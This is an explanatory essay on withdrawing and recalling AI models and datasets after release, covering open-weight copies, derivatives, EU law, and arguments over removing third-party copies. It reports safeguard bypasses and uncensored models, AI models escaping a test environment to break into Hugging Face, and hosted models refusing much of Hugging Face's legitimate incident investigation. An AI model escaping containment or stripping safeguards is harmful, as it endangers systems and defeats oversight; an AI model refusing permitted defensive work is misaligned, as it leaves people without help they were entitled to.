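# Containing AI Models and Research After Publication

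## What can and cannot be taken back after release

AI developers sometimes withdraw things they have published. A company takes a model offline a few days after its launch, or a research group deletes a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawal means that the developer, or the website that hosts the material, stops distributing it. Recall means getting back or disabling the copies that other people already hold. Withdrawal usually takes minutes, but nobody knows how to reliably recall most of what AI developers publish. Copies therefore tend to remain after a withdrawal, and people tend to disagree about what should happen to them.

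A current AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces (often billions of them), and a much smaller amount of code that runs them. Anyone who has the code and an ordinary weights file can run the model without the developer's permission, even if the developer has gone out of business.

### What there is to withdraw

Most people use AI through a hosted model. The weights stay on the operator's servers, and users send requests and get answers. The operator can withdraw such a model almost completely, because nobody outside can run it once the operator stops answering requests. Users keep only what the model has already produced, such as text or code, and whatever they learned from it.

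Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines. Deleting the download page stops new downloads from that page, but everyone who already has the weights keeps a model as capable as before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month from one website.

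Code is easy to copy and keep. When a developer withdraws it, the corrections and updates stop, and old copies slowly become outdated as the software around them changes. Someone who has the code but not the weights would still have to train the model, and the code is only part of what that requires.

A withdrawn dataset survives in copies and in the models that people have already trained on it. Deleting the data does not change those models' weights.

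The published method consists of the paper, code, data description and settings from which others could train a similar model. A journal can retract a paper and its authors can take down the text, but readers still know what they read. A group with enough skill and hardware may be able to build a model of similar ability without the original weights. This is called replication, and finding and deleting copies of the weights cannot prevent it.

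Whether a release can be taken back depends on whether people need the developer's continued cooperation to use it. They do for a hosted model, but for everything else on the list they needed that cooperation only once, when they downloaded or read it.

### The path of an open-weight file

Suppose a developer finishes a language model with seven billion weights and uploads it to a model hub, a website where people share models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, holds more than two million models. Before the upload, the developer decides whether to publish the model at all, under what licence, and whether to begin with a limited group of testers, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment. After the upload, the developer can still edit the page, replace the file or delete it.

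Anyone who downloads a released model has a complete working copy with no connection to the developer. If the developer later finds a fault and uploads a repaired version, people with the old file can choose whether to switch to it. They can also disable any filter supplied with the model to block harmful requests, which Casper and colleagues call trivial for anyone who has the weights. The developer also does not know how many copies exist. Hubs count downloads, but Longpre and colleagues found that automated software inflates the raw counts by repeatedly fetching certain old models without any real use. Download counts also do not record what people do with the file afterwards.

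Some people who download a model alter it. The most common alteration is compression, or quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. A model with seven billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it fills roughly 3.5 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop can run it with some loss of quality. Other users train the model further on their own material (fine-tuning) or merge it with a second model. A single release can have many of these derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, gives the example of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen compressed.

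The people who made the derivatives upload them under their own accounts. From this point on, every file on the hub is a third-party copy or a derivative that somebody other than the original developer keeps or shares. The developer can ask the account holder or the hub to take a file down, and can perhaps invoke the licence, but cannot delete it. The files may also be hard to find. Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they descend from, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), and more than half have no documentation page.

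Much of the re-uploading is routine work by people with no tie to the developer. The most detailed count covers an unusual kind of model, open-weight models modified to remove their trained-in refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 each. Some of the people making these copies run semi-automatic conversion services and take requests from the public. 10a Labs concludes that a model's availability no longer depends on whoever first made it, because deleting the original leaves copies on a network of mirrors, some of them outside Hugging Face.

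That conclusion is sound as far as it goes, but the average hides an uneven spread. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the repackagings, more than nine each, so many other models must have attracted few or none. The same data also partly counts against the conclusion, because strangers' copies can disappear too, and many can disappear at once when a few accounts hold most of them. Three accounts made 52% of all the repackagings, and one of the three, which made 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face together with its models.

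When a developer deletes the original page, links to it break, and so does any program that fetches the weights from that address each time it starts. Copies on private disks and under other accounts remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) documents this re-uploading in the trade in image models for making fake nude pictures on the forum 4chan. Nearly all the models that users shared there came through a single archive site that keeps models removed from other hosts. Of the models on that site, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once and were still available for download.

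The figure shows that people in that community commonly re-upload models after they are deleted. It is not a survival rate, because the researchers collected models that people were still sharing and would have missed any model whose copies were all gone.

### A hosted model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused the withdrawal of two hosted models. About three weeks passed between their launch and their restoration. The American company Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, meaning measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or make the service block them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

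Anthropic received the order that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export control directive required the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

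Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models remained available. The interruption also affected businesses whose products sent requests to the two models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) urged these businesses to search their systems for such connections, and described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

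On 26 June the government approved a partial return of Mythos 5, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and general access returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

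Anthropic could end access for everyone within hours, repair the service and then restore access for everyone. It could have done none of this with a downloaded file. Reversibility matters as much as speed because it limits the harm done by a mistaken withdrawal, and Anthropic maintained that this one was mistaken. Its tests found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right, the model added little marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available tools, and the shutdown took very little away from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had every reason to want its product back.

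This kind of control is a drawback for some customers. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported growing interest in open-weight models after the shutdown from businesses that did not want to build on something a government could switch off. These businesses prefer open-weight models because released files are hard to contain.

### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in European law

Anthropic's statement objected to "recalling a commercial model". For a hosted model, the word causes no confusion, because withdrawal and recall are the same when nobody else has a copy. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes the two. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as any measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling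 the use" of a system that deployers already have.

This definition suits a faulty machine better than a downloaded model, because a person who sends back a file still has a copy. Taking the model out of service or disabling it requires someone to act on the computer where it runs. The developer has no access to that computer, and an ordinary weights file contains no off switch, so the developer can only ask the holder to delete the model. Such a request might satisfy the definition, which covers any measure "aiming" at the result, whether or not it succeeds.

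The neighbouring definitions leave further gaps. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist with a copy at home is therefore not a deployer, and recall appears not to reach that copy. Making a system available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free, so a volunteer who re-uploads a file for nothing is arguably neither deploying the system nor making it available on the market. Article 3 also defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which it treats as separate from general-purpose AI models. Yet *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model". Neither article spells out what a provider would have to do to recall a model that strangers have already downloaded.

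### Why developers withdraw

The reason for a withdrawal bears on what ought to happen to the copies, and the reasons differ a good deal.

- The developer missed a test, or a test after release turned up a fault, as with GPT-4o. If the weights are public, other people can run the missing test on a copy, and they may find nothing alarming. The lapse was then one of procedure, and the case for pursuing copies is thin.
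- People are misusing the model, or somebody fears they will, which was the ground for the order against Fable 5. Here the case for removal depends on marginal risk. If equally capable models are a click away, taking down copies of this one achieves little.
- The material is itself unlawful, for instance a dataset that turns out to contain images of child sexual abuse. Each copy is then objectionable on its own account, however many others exist.
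- Someone has a legal claim, say over copyright or private information. The claim may hold against the developer and not against a later holder, or against both, and a settlement can end it.
- The developer has changed its commercial plans. Old copies then threaten nobody's safety, and the people who built products or research on the model have good reason to keep theirs.

Real cases mix these reasons, and a developer may give none at all, which leaves anyone holding a copy to guess.

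People disagree about what to do with third-party copies. Some want hubs and developers to remove them, arguing that a model that is harder to find will do less harm even if a few copies survive. Others would leave the copies available because researchers and existing users depend on them and determined wrongdoers will get the model anyway. A third group regards release as final and would rather put the effort into deciding whether to publish and defending against misuse.

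## The case for removing copies of withdrawn models

People who want third-party copies removed usually expect some to remain. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a Stanford Internet Observatory report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), Thiel (2023) called for an end to the distribution of certain image models "where feasible". *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, asks hosts to "do their best" to take such models down. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can roll back every copy of a released model, but that removal by hosts is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users".

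Supporters of removal hope that fewer people will misuse the models. Their other main reason is that distributing some models wrongs particular people, no matter how many other sites do the same.

### The argument from effort

The argument about misusers has five premises.

1. Many people who would misuse a model will not work hard to get one.
2. They look for models on a few large hubs.
3. Once the hubs take a model down, finding a copy takes longer and carries more risk.
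4. Some of those people then give up.
5. Having fewer misusers is worth what removal costs everyone else.

The first four are empirical. The last is a judgement about how bad the misuse is and how much legitimate users lose, so someone could accept the first four and still oppose removal.

Bengio and colleagues write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though they cite no study for it. If they are right, hubs should pay particular attention to derivatives, because someone who wants to misuse a model but cannot remove its safeguards has little use for the original and needs a version that somebody else has already altered. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a single modification can put a model with weakened safeguards in many people's hands. A hub that deleted the original but kept its uncensored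 derivatives would therefore leave up the files that casual misusers want most.

The premise would be wrong if investigations of real cases showed that most misusers alter models themselves or already belong to groups that trade them. This may be true of people who make sexual abuse images of children. Thorn reports that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, are the most popular means of making such images in dark-web communities dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. Removing a download page is unlikely to stop many people who have already gone to the trouble of joining a hidden forum.

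Thorn also describes children who use "nudifying" apps to bully their classmates. These children are much closer to casual misusers, but they use a finished app and may never have heard of a model hub. Removing a model affects them only if the app's operator needs the hub, and an operator with a business to protect has probably kept a copy.

Most of the evidence that misusers rely on large hubs is about where models are hosted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable model variants intended for making images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them hosted on Civitai. The study examined two of the largest hubs, Civitai and Hugging Face, so it did not measure how many variants circulate on smaller sites or in private groups. It also does not show how people reach download pages. If most people follow links from a forum, its members can replace a dead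 link with a working one, and removing a model from the hub makes it only slightly harder to get.

Removing copies of a withdrawn model could lengthen the search for one. Hubs already have milder ways to make a model harder to find or use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes several: a hub can require an account before a download, keep a model off its "popular" pages, or switch off the one-click tools that run a model on a rented server. Switching off those tools mainly hinders people without technical skills. Removal goes further, because the searcher has to find another copy and check that it is what its uploader claims. The file may carry malware, and asking strangers for it may attract attention.

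However, other people can undo much of this. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, volunteers re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate site for finding them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The premise would not hold for any model that a beginner could still find in a few minutes of ordinary searching.

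The hardest part to establish is whether people then give up. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) raises the possibility that users would move elsewhere if Hugging Face tightened its reporting requirements. They might also stay on the hub and choose a similar model. A fall in one hub's downloads would not show whether people had stopped or moved. A useful study would count the use of the removed model and its substitutes on all the main sites, before and after the removal. If the total stayed level, either nobody gave up or newcomers replaced those who did.

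### What supports the "significant barrier" claim

The *International AI Safety Report* matters to this debate because over 100 experts contributed to it and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can make it difficult for "some actors" to find a copy of a model by removing it, but that motivated actors can still get one if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

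The only source cited for the claim about casual users is the Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from the forum 4chan. That page can at most show how Hugging Face dealt with the model. It cannot show how many people looked for the model, failed to find it and gave up, which we would need to know to support the claim of "a significant barrier to many".

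The claim is therefore an expert judgement unsupported by measurement. It may well be correct, since people often abandon things that become inconvenient, but citing the report adds no evidence for it. Counts of surviving files, such as those from the 4chan archive, do not settle the question either, because they do not measure how many people stopped looking.

Bengio and colleagues also avoid recommending policies. Their list of available mitigations includes terms of service that let hosts remove harmfully modified models, but they do not advise hosts to track down every copy of a withdrawn model.

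### The claims of people depicted

Suppose someone builds a model to produce sexual images of a particular woman and uploads it to two sites. If distributing the model wrongs her, each site that distributes it wrongs her separately. She therefore has a claim against each site to remove its copy, even if the other site keeps the model available and the removal prevents no images.

The argument can therefore succeed even if no one gives up searching, but only if there is reason to think that distributing the model is itself wrong. Hosts' own statements provide some support for this. In a Teen Vogue article, Hugging Face executives called nonconsensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice", a description that Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted against the company. Hugging Face's ethics group also lists "consentful" technology as one of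 its categories, meaning technology that supports the self-determination of both its users and the people it affects.

A host can reply that a model is different from the images it generates. Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that expressly forbids models of real people. Such a model produces sexual content only when a user asks for it, so the host could say the user alone is responsible.

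This reply is weak when the model's purpose is obvious from its sample images or from the community that made it. A hub also has a harder time presenting itself as a bystander if it helps people improve a tool as well as storing the file. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the European nonprofit AI Forensics found that users can compare, benchmark and optimise deepfake tools on Hugging Face.

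The claim has limits. Two of the re-uploaded Civitai models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people may want those to mock or criticise him. A host would have to consider who each model depicts and how people use it. The claim also does not apply to most withdrawn models. If a developer withdraws a general language model because somebody missed a safety test, for example, there is no depicted person to complain.

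It is also unclear how much this argument has influenced hosts. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai attributed its ban to pressure from payment processors and to new legislation. Some of the legislation may reflect the interests of the people depicted, but a host responding to its payment processors may reverse its policy when the pressure stops.

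### The child-protection position

Child-protection groups rely on both arguments. Thiel's report concerned LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion online images. Developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion models. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, then used similarity searches and classifiers to find more candidates. The total was 3,226 suspected abuse images, according to Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*.

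The same article quotes the recommendation that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", unless someone had applied safety measures to them. This covers derivatives as well as the original model.

In August 2024, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, took it down from Hugging Face that week. Thorn found no sign of similar action on GitHub or Civitai.

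Thorn has two objections to such models, and they call for different remedies. The first is that the abuse images helped shape the weights, and therefore whatever the model produces, even when the output is innocent. Thorn wants hosts to remove models trained on abuse material until someone rebuilds them without it. The second is that a model can produce new abuse images. Rebuilding may not prevent this, because a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Thorn says that leading technology companies and child-safety advocates agree on removing any model capable of producing such images, at least until someone adds mitigations.

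In April 2024, Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human announced a set of commitments with ten companies, including Civitai, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. In the text, published by Meta (2024), the companies promise to minimise their hosting of other people's models that generate abuse images, and to have clear rules prohibiting such models. These promises cover what each company hosts and do not oblige anyone to pursue copies elsewhere. Hugging Face helped write the accompanying paper but was not among the eleven companies that had signed by 2025.

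Civitai's record is the most relevant, because its business is hosting models that other people upload. The figures it gave Thorn (2025) include the following:

- It had removed 183 models optimised for generating abuse images after they were already on the site.
- It had stopped over 400 attempts to upload such models.
- It kept a database of digital fingerprints to prevent people from re-uploading models it had removed.

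Thorn noted that Civitai still did not assess models before hosting them and had not reviewed the ones it already hosted, so nobody knows what share of the problem the 183 represent. Another signatory, the image-generation company Invoke, reported using Thorn's list of fingerprints to block problematic models.

The other signatories' reporting is uneven. For *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report covering all the signatories, companies could answer a survey or point to transparency reports they had already published. Thorn did not audit any of the information. Civitai's figures are evidence that a hub can find and remove such models when it tries, but they do not measure how many people stopped making abuse images as a result.

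### Whether removal has to be complete

Removing a model from the main hubs can reduce the number of people who use it, even if copies survive elsewhere, because getting one takes more effort. Suppose a thousand people want a model for making abuse images, and two hundred give up when the main hubs remove it. Two hundred fewer people then make the images, even though the other eight hundred still have the model. The most common objection to removal is that it is pointless while a single copy survives, but that would be true only if the aim were to make the model unavailable to everyone.

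The harm would probably fall by less than a fifth, because the people who give up would likely have made the fewest images. A partial reduction still helps when each use adds to the harm. Thorn explains that realistic AI-generated images make it harder for investigators to identify real children who need help. When Thorn sampled the abuse files shared in the communities it studied, only about one per cent were such images, so a large increase is still possible.

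Low marginal risk is a more serious problem for the argument than surviving copies, because the two hundred people may download a similar model instead. Thorn's case is stronger than most on this point, because it considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" due to its training data.

### Skilled and well-funded users

Removing copies is least effective against people with skill, money and a strong motive, because they can save a copy on the day of release or find one later through people they know. One capable group may be enough to cause some harms, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and discouraging hundreds of casual users would do little to reduce that danger.

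Removing copies is of limited use against the most powerful models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Most of the casual users whom removal might discourage cannot run these models at full size anyway. Removal is likely to discourage more people when the model is a small image generator that runs on a home computer.

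Compressed copies let some casual users run larger models that otherwise only well-funded groups could run, so removing the copies might keep some of those users from running them. A well-funded group does not need the copies, because it can run the original weights.

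## The case for leaving copies available

People who would leave third-party copies available worry mainly about who loses access when a host removes them. Skilled misusers can usually get the model anyway, so the people cut off are more often researchers repeating an experiment, companies with products built on the model, and people investigating what went wrong with it. If other models could do the same harm, removing the copies causes these losses while preventing very little harm.

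Few people who argue for leaving copies available write about withdrawn models in particular. Hugging Face and the companies that develop open-weight models mostly defend openness in general, and the best-known complaints from researchers are about hosted models. Some of these arguments also apply to copies of a withdrawn model, but others barely do.

### Marginal risk

The main argument depends on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. Its 25 authors included employees of Hugging Face, Meta and EleutherAI, which all host or release open models, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

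Their method has four main steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Estimate how much harm open models add, given the answers to the first three.

Two further steps examine how easily new defences could deal with the added harm and which assumptions the estimate depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

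The method compares open models as a group with closed models and older technology. A host deciding whether to keep one withdrawn model available is judging only that model, so the other open-weight models also count as tools people already have.

Suppose a developer withdraws a general chat model because somebody skipped a safety test, and the host worries that fraudsters will use the model to write convincing emails to chosen victims. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand, and they can download many other chat models of similar ability. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Removing the copies would leave fraudsters about as capable as before, so the copies add almost no harm.

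Now suppose the withdrawn model is an image generator that somebody trained further to make sexual pictures of one real woman. The threat comes from both people who know her and strangers. Such pictures predate these models, and Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram that used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. The defences mostly deal with finished pictures. The nonprofit Stop NCII, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. The model adds a great deal of harm because it lets someone with no skill make new pictures of her whenever they like. A general image generator is not a ready substitute, since somebody would first have to collect photographs of her and train it on them.

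Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sexual images of real people, for which they judged the marginal risk of open models considerable. They thought it generally impossible to stop the spread of general-purpose image generators, many of which run on a phone or laptop. But they called crackdowns on models tailored to make such images "feasible and warranted". Marginal risk therefore supports keeping the chat model and removing the model of the woman.

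The argument for keeping the chat model has a weakness. Suppose ten equally capable models, each with a different host, all turn out to be dangerous. Removing one achieves nothing while the other nine remain, so if each host considers only its own model, all ten will stay available, even though removing them all might have reduced the harm. To remove them all, the hosts would have to assess the models together and act at about the same time, which is hard to arrange among competitors.

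Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen risks. The second limit matters for a model withdrawn over a missed test, because nobody yet knows what the test would have found. Someone has to run the test on a copy of the model before the host can be confident that it is no worse than comparable models.

### What disappears with a model

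In March 2023, OpenAI retired Codex, a hosted model that wrote computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that the company announced the decision on a Monday and planned to end support that Thursday. The article estimates that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. It bases this on a search of one large online archive, which found 96 computer science papers written after August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts.

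The article calls 96 a likely undercount because the search missed papers published elsewhere and papers still in progress. The search could also have included papers that mentioned Codex without relying on it. The European Open Source AI Index also gives "nearly a hundred". The number indicates the scale of the problem, but not how many results became impossible to check.

OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, but this does not help someone trying to repeat an experiment. If the new model gives a different result, she cannot tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that research on a retired model "expires along with" it. They cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much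 as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

Losing access to a model does the most harm to research on how it generally behaves, because testing those claims requires running the model again. Some other research can be checked without the model. People can check a mathematical proof that a model produced, and a saved transcript can show that a model once did a particular thing.

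A repaired version may not be a substitute either. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters. If a developer withdraws such a model and replaces it with one that refuses more requests, experiments like these may no longer be possible.

Replacing a model is also a problem for businesses. According to AI Snake Oil, GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings, so a developer who switched could end up with a worse product. Even an equally good replacement may behave differently, so the developer has to test the product again, and developers using Codex had three days to do this.

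Auditors may need a withdrawn model as evidence. When OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, nobody outside the company had the weights. Outsiders who want to know why the update had that effect must rely on OpenAI's explanation and on saved conversations. If the weights had been public, outsiders could have tested the explanation by running the faulty and restored versions side by side.

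Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were all hosted models, so their withdrawal shows what people lose when no outside copies exist. Withdrawing an open-weight model does less damage, because a researcher who saved the file can still repeat her experiment and a company that stored it can keep its product running. But people who arrive later, such as a critic who wants to check the researcher's result, still need a public copy. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if they have the resources, to store a copy they can share where the licence allows.

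This is a good argument for keeping at least one reliable copy, but a much weaker one for leaving up every copy on every hub, or derivatives that nobody has used in research.

### Volunteers and the hub

Some volunteers already keep copies for others in *backups*, an account on the Hugging Face hub. It listed 15 models and two datasets, including a copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a language model with 685 billion weights. The volunteers appealed to Hugging Face, "please don't delete this org, HF!", and argued that the copies should take up no additional storage because of the storage system the account used.

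The models on the page that had a download count showed only 5 to 39 downloads, but few people need a backup while the original is still available. The archive keeps a model available if its developer withdraws it. A more serious weakness is that the archive is on Hugging Face itself, so if the hub decides to remove a model everywhere, it can delete the backup along with the original.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, told a TechCrunch podcast that the company has to be permissive towards contributors to its hub, even though a few troublemakers may spoil things for everyone else. According to the French technology site Clubic, she fears that repeated cyberattacks will force open platforms to restrict access just as openness has won wide public support. One possible restriction, allowing only verified members to publish models, would make it harder for independent researchers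 and hobbyists to take part.

Solaiman's worry is also relevant to withdrawn models, because the people who back up other people's models are often hobbyists whom a verification rule might exclude. She was discussing security, though, and her reported remarks don't address withdrawn models.

### The July 2026 open letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter asking US lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) describes two threats to open models at the time: some lawmakers had proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies that make open models.

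The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, as Constantin pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but still not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text.

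The signatories argue that open-weight models let smaller organisations use advanced AI without training their own, and that competition between models lowers prices. Customers can run the models on their own machines, so they do not depend on a single supplier. Outside researchers can find faults in the models, and people defending computer systems can use models as capable as those attackers use. Many signatories also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia.

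The signatories do not discuss what should happen to a model after its developer withdraws it. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but treat this as a risk that does not justify a ban. Their arguments about access and competition require a good supply of open-weight models, and losing one of many comparable models hardly affects that supply.

The argument about customer control applies more directly. A company that has adapted a model to its own work has a reason to want that particular model, and so do its partners and new employees. The argument about outside scrutiny also applies, since researchers have good reason to examine a withdrawn model with a suspected fault. But the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Someone could sign the letter and still support removing the model of the woman, because the harm from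 such models is well documented.

### Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the material to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused a large part of the work.

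Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said, "We defended ourselves with an open model". Hugging Face has a business reason to publicise the story because it hosts such models, but it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

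The episode weakens an assumption in the marginal-risk assessment. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. At Hugging Face, the defenders had to switch tools during an emergency, while no usage policy restrained the attacking system. This makes open-weight models more valuable to defenders, but attackers can download the same models, so the low estimate of risk needs rechecking.

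The story only weakly supports keeping withdrawn models available. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before, according to Forkast, and had not withdrawn it. The investigators needed a capable open-weight model that would do the work, and a different one might have been enough. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model before an attack and have it ready on their own machines. An organisation that does this keeps its copy if a hub later removes the model.

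Removing copies would hurt defenders most if the withdrawn model were much better at security work than anything else they could download. But attackers would probably want that model too, and the same advantage would make its marginal risk high.

### Models with no legitimate use

One objection is that the usual reasons for leaving copies up do not apply to some withdrawn models, because they have no legitimate users to protect. Nobody needs public access to a model whose only purpose is to make sexual pictures of a woman who never agreed to them. Researchers can study image generation with models of people who consented, so calling such a model an experiment does not justify keeping it public.

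Supporters of open access can reply that hosts will make mistakes if they judge models by their likely uses. This is a fair worry about general models, which people use in many ways the host never sees, but it is less persuasive when a model plainly has only one use.

A few people might still need such a model. Police may want it as evidence, and researchers may want to use it to learn to recognise the pictures it makes. These are reasons to let a small number of people keep a copy under supervision, but they do not require a public download page.

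### Restricted archives for researchers

One proposed compromise is for hubs to remove the public copies while an archive keeps the model for researchers it has vetted. The archive could run the model on its own servers, so researchers could use it without downloading the weights.

Such an archive would have to offer more than a chat window. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* distinguishes several kinds of access that researchers use. Some work requires changing a model's internal values, and some requires the training data or snapshots saved during training. An archive that offered only questions and answers would let people repeat many tests of behaviour but not investigate how the model produced its answers.

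OpenAI offered something similar for Codex after researchers complained about its retirement. They could apply for continued access through a form, and OpenAI decided whom to admit. AI Snake Oil objected that nobody knew who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people would get in. The access was also for "a limited period of time", which the company did not specify, and a temporary programme only postpones the loss of reproducibility.

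A developer also has a conflict of interest when it decides who may examine a model it withdrew because of its own mistake. A university or public library might be more impartial, but it would need permission to keep the model and money to run it. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1-0528 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at that precision requires expensive specialised hardware.

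Even a well-run archive would not serve everyone who loses access. Businesses could not build products on it, and a hobbyist or freelance journalist might fail the vetting. The archive also reduces misuse only if public copies on other sites become harder to find. Otherwise, the vetting mainly inconveniences researchers who follow the rules.

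## The case for treating release as final

People who regard release as final think that containing a model afterwards is too unreliable to count on. They want developers to assume that published weights will stay public, and to make the difficult decisions before release. In December 2025, Shakeel Hashim's article *The problem with DeepSeek*, in Transformer, criticised the Chinese developer for releasing a capable open-weight model with no published safety tests. Hashim wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities before release "because once it's out there, it can't be taken back".

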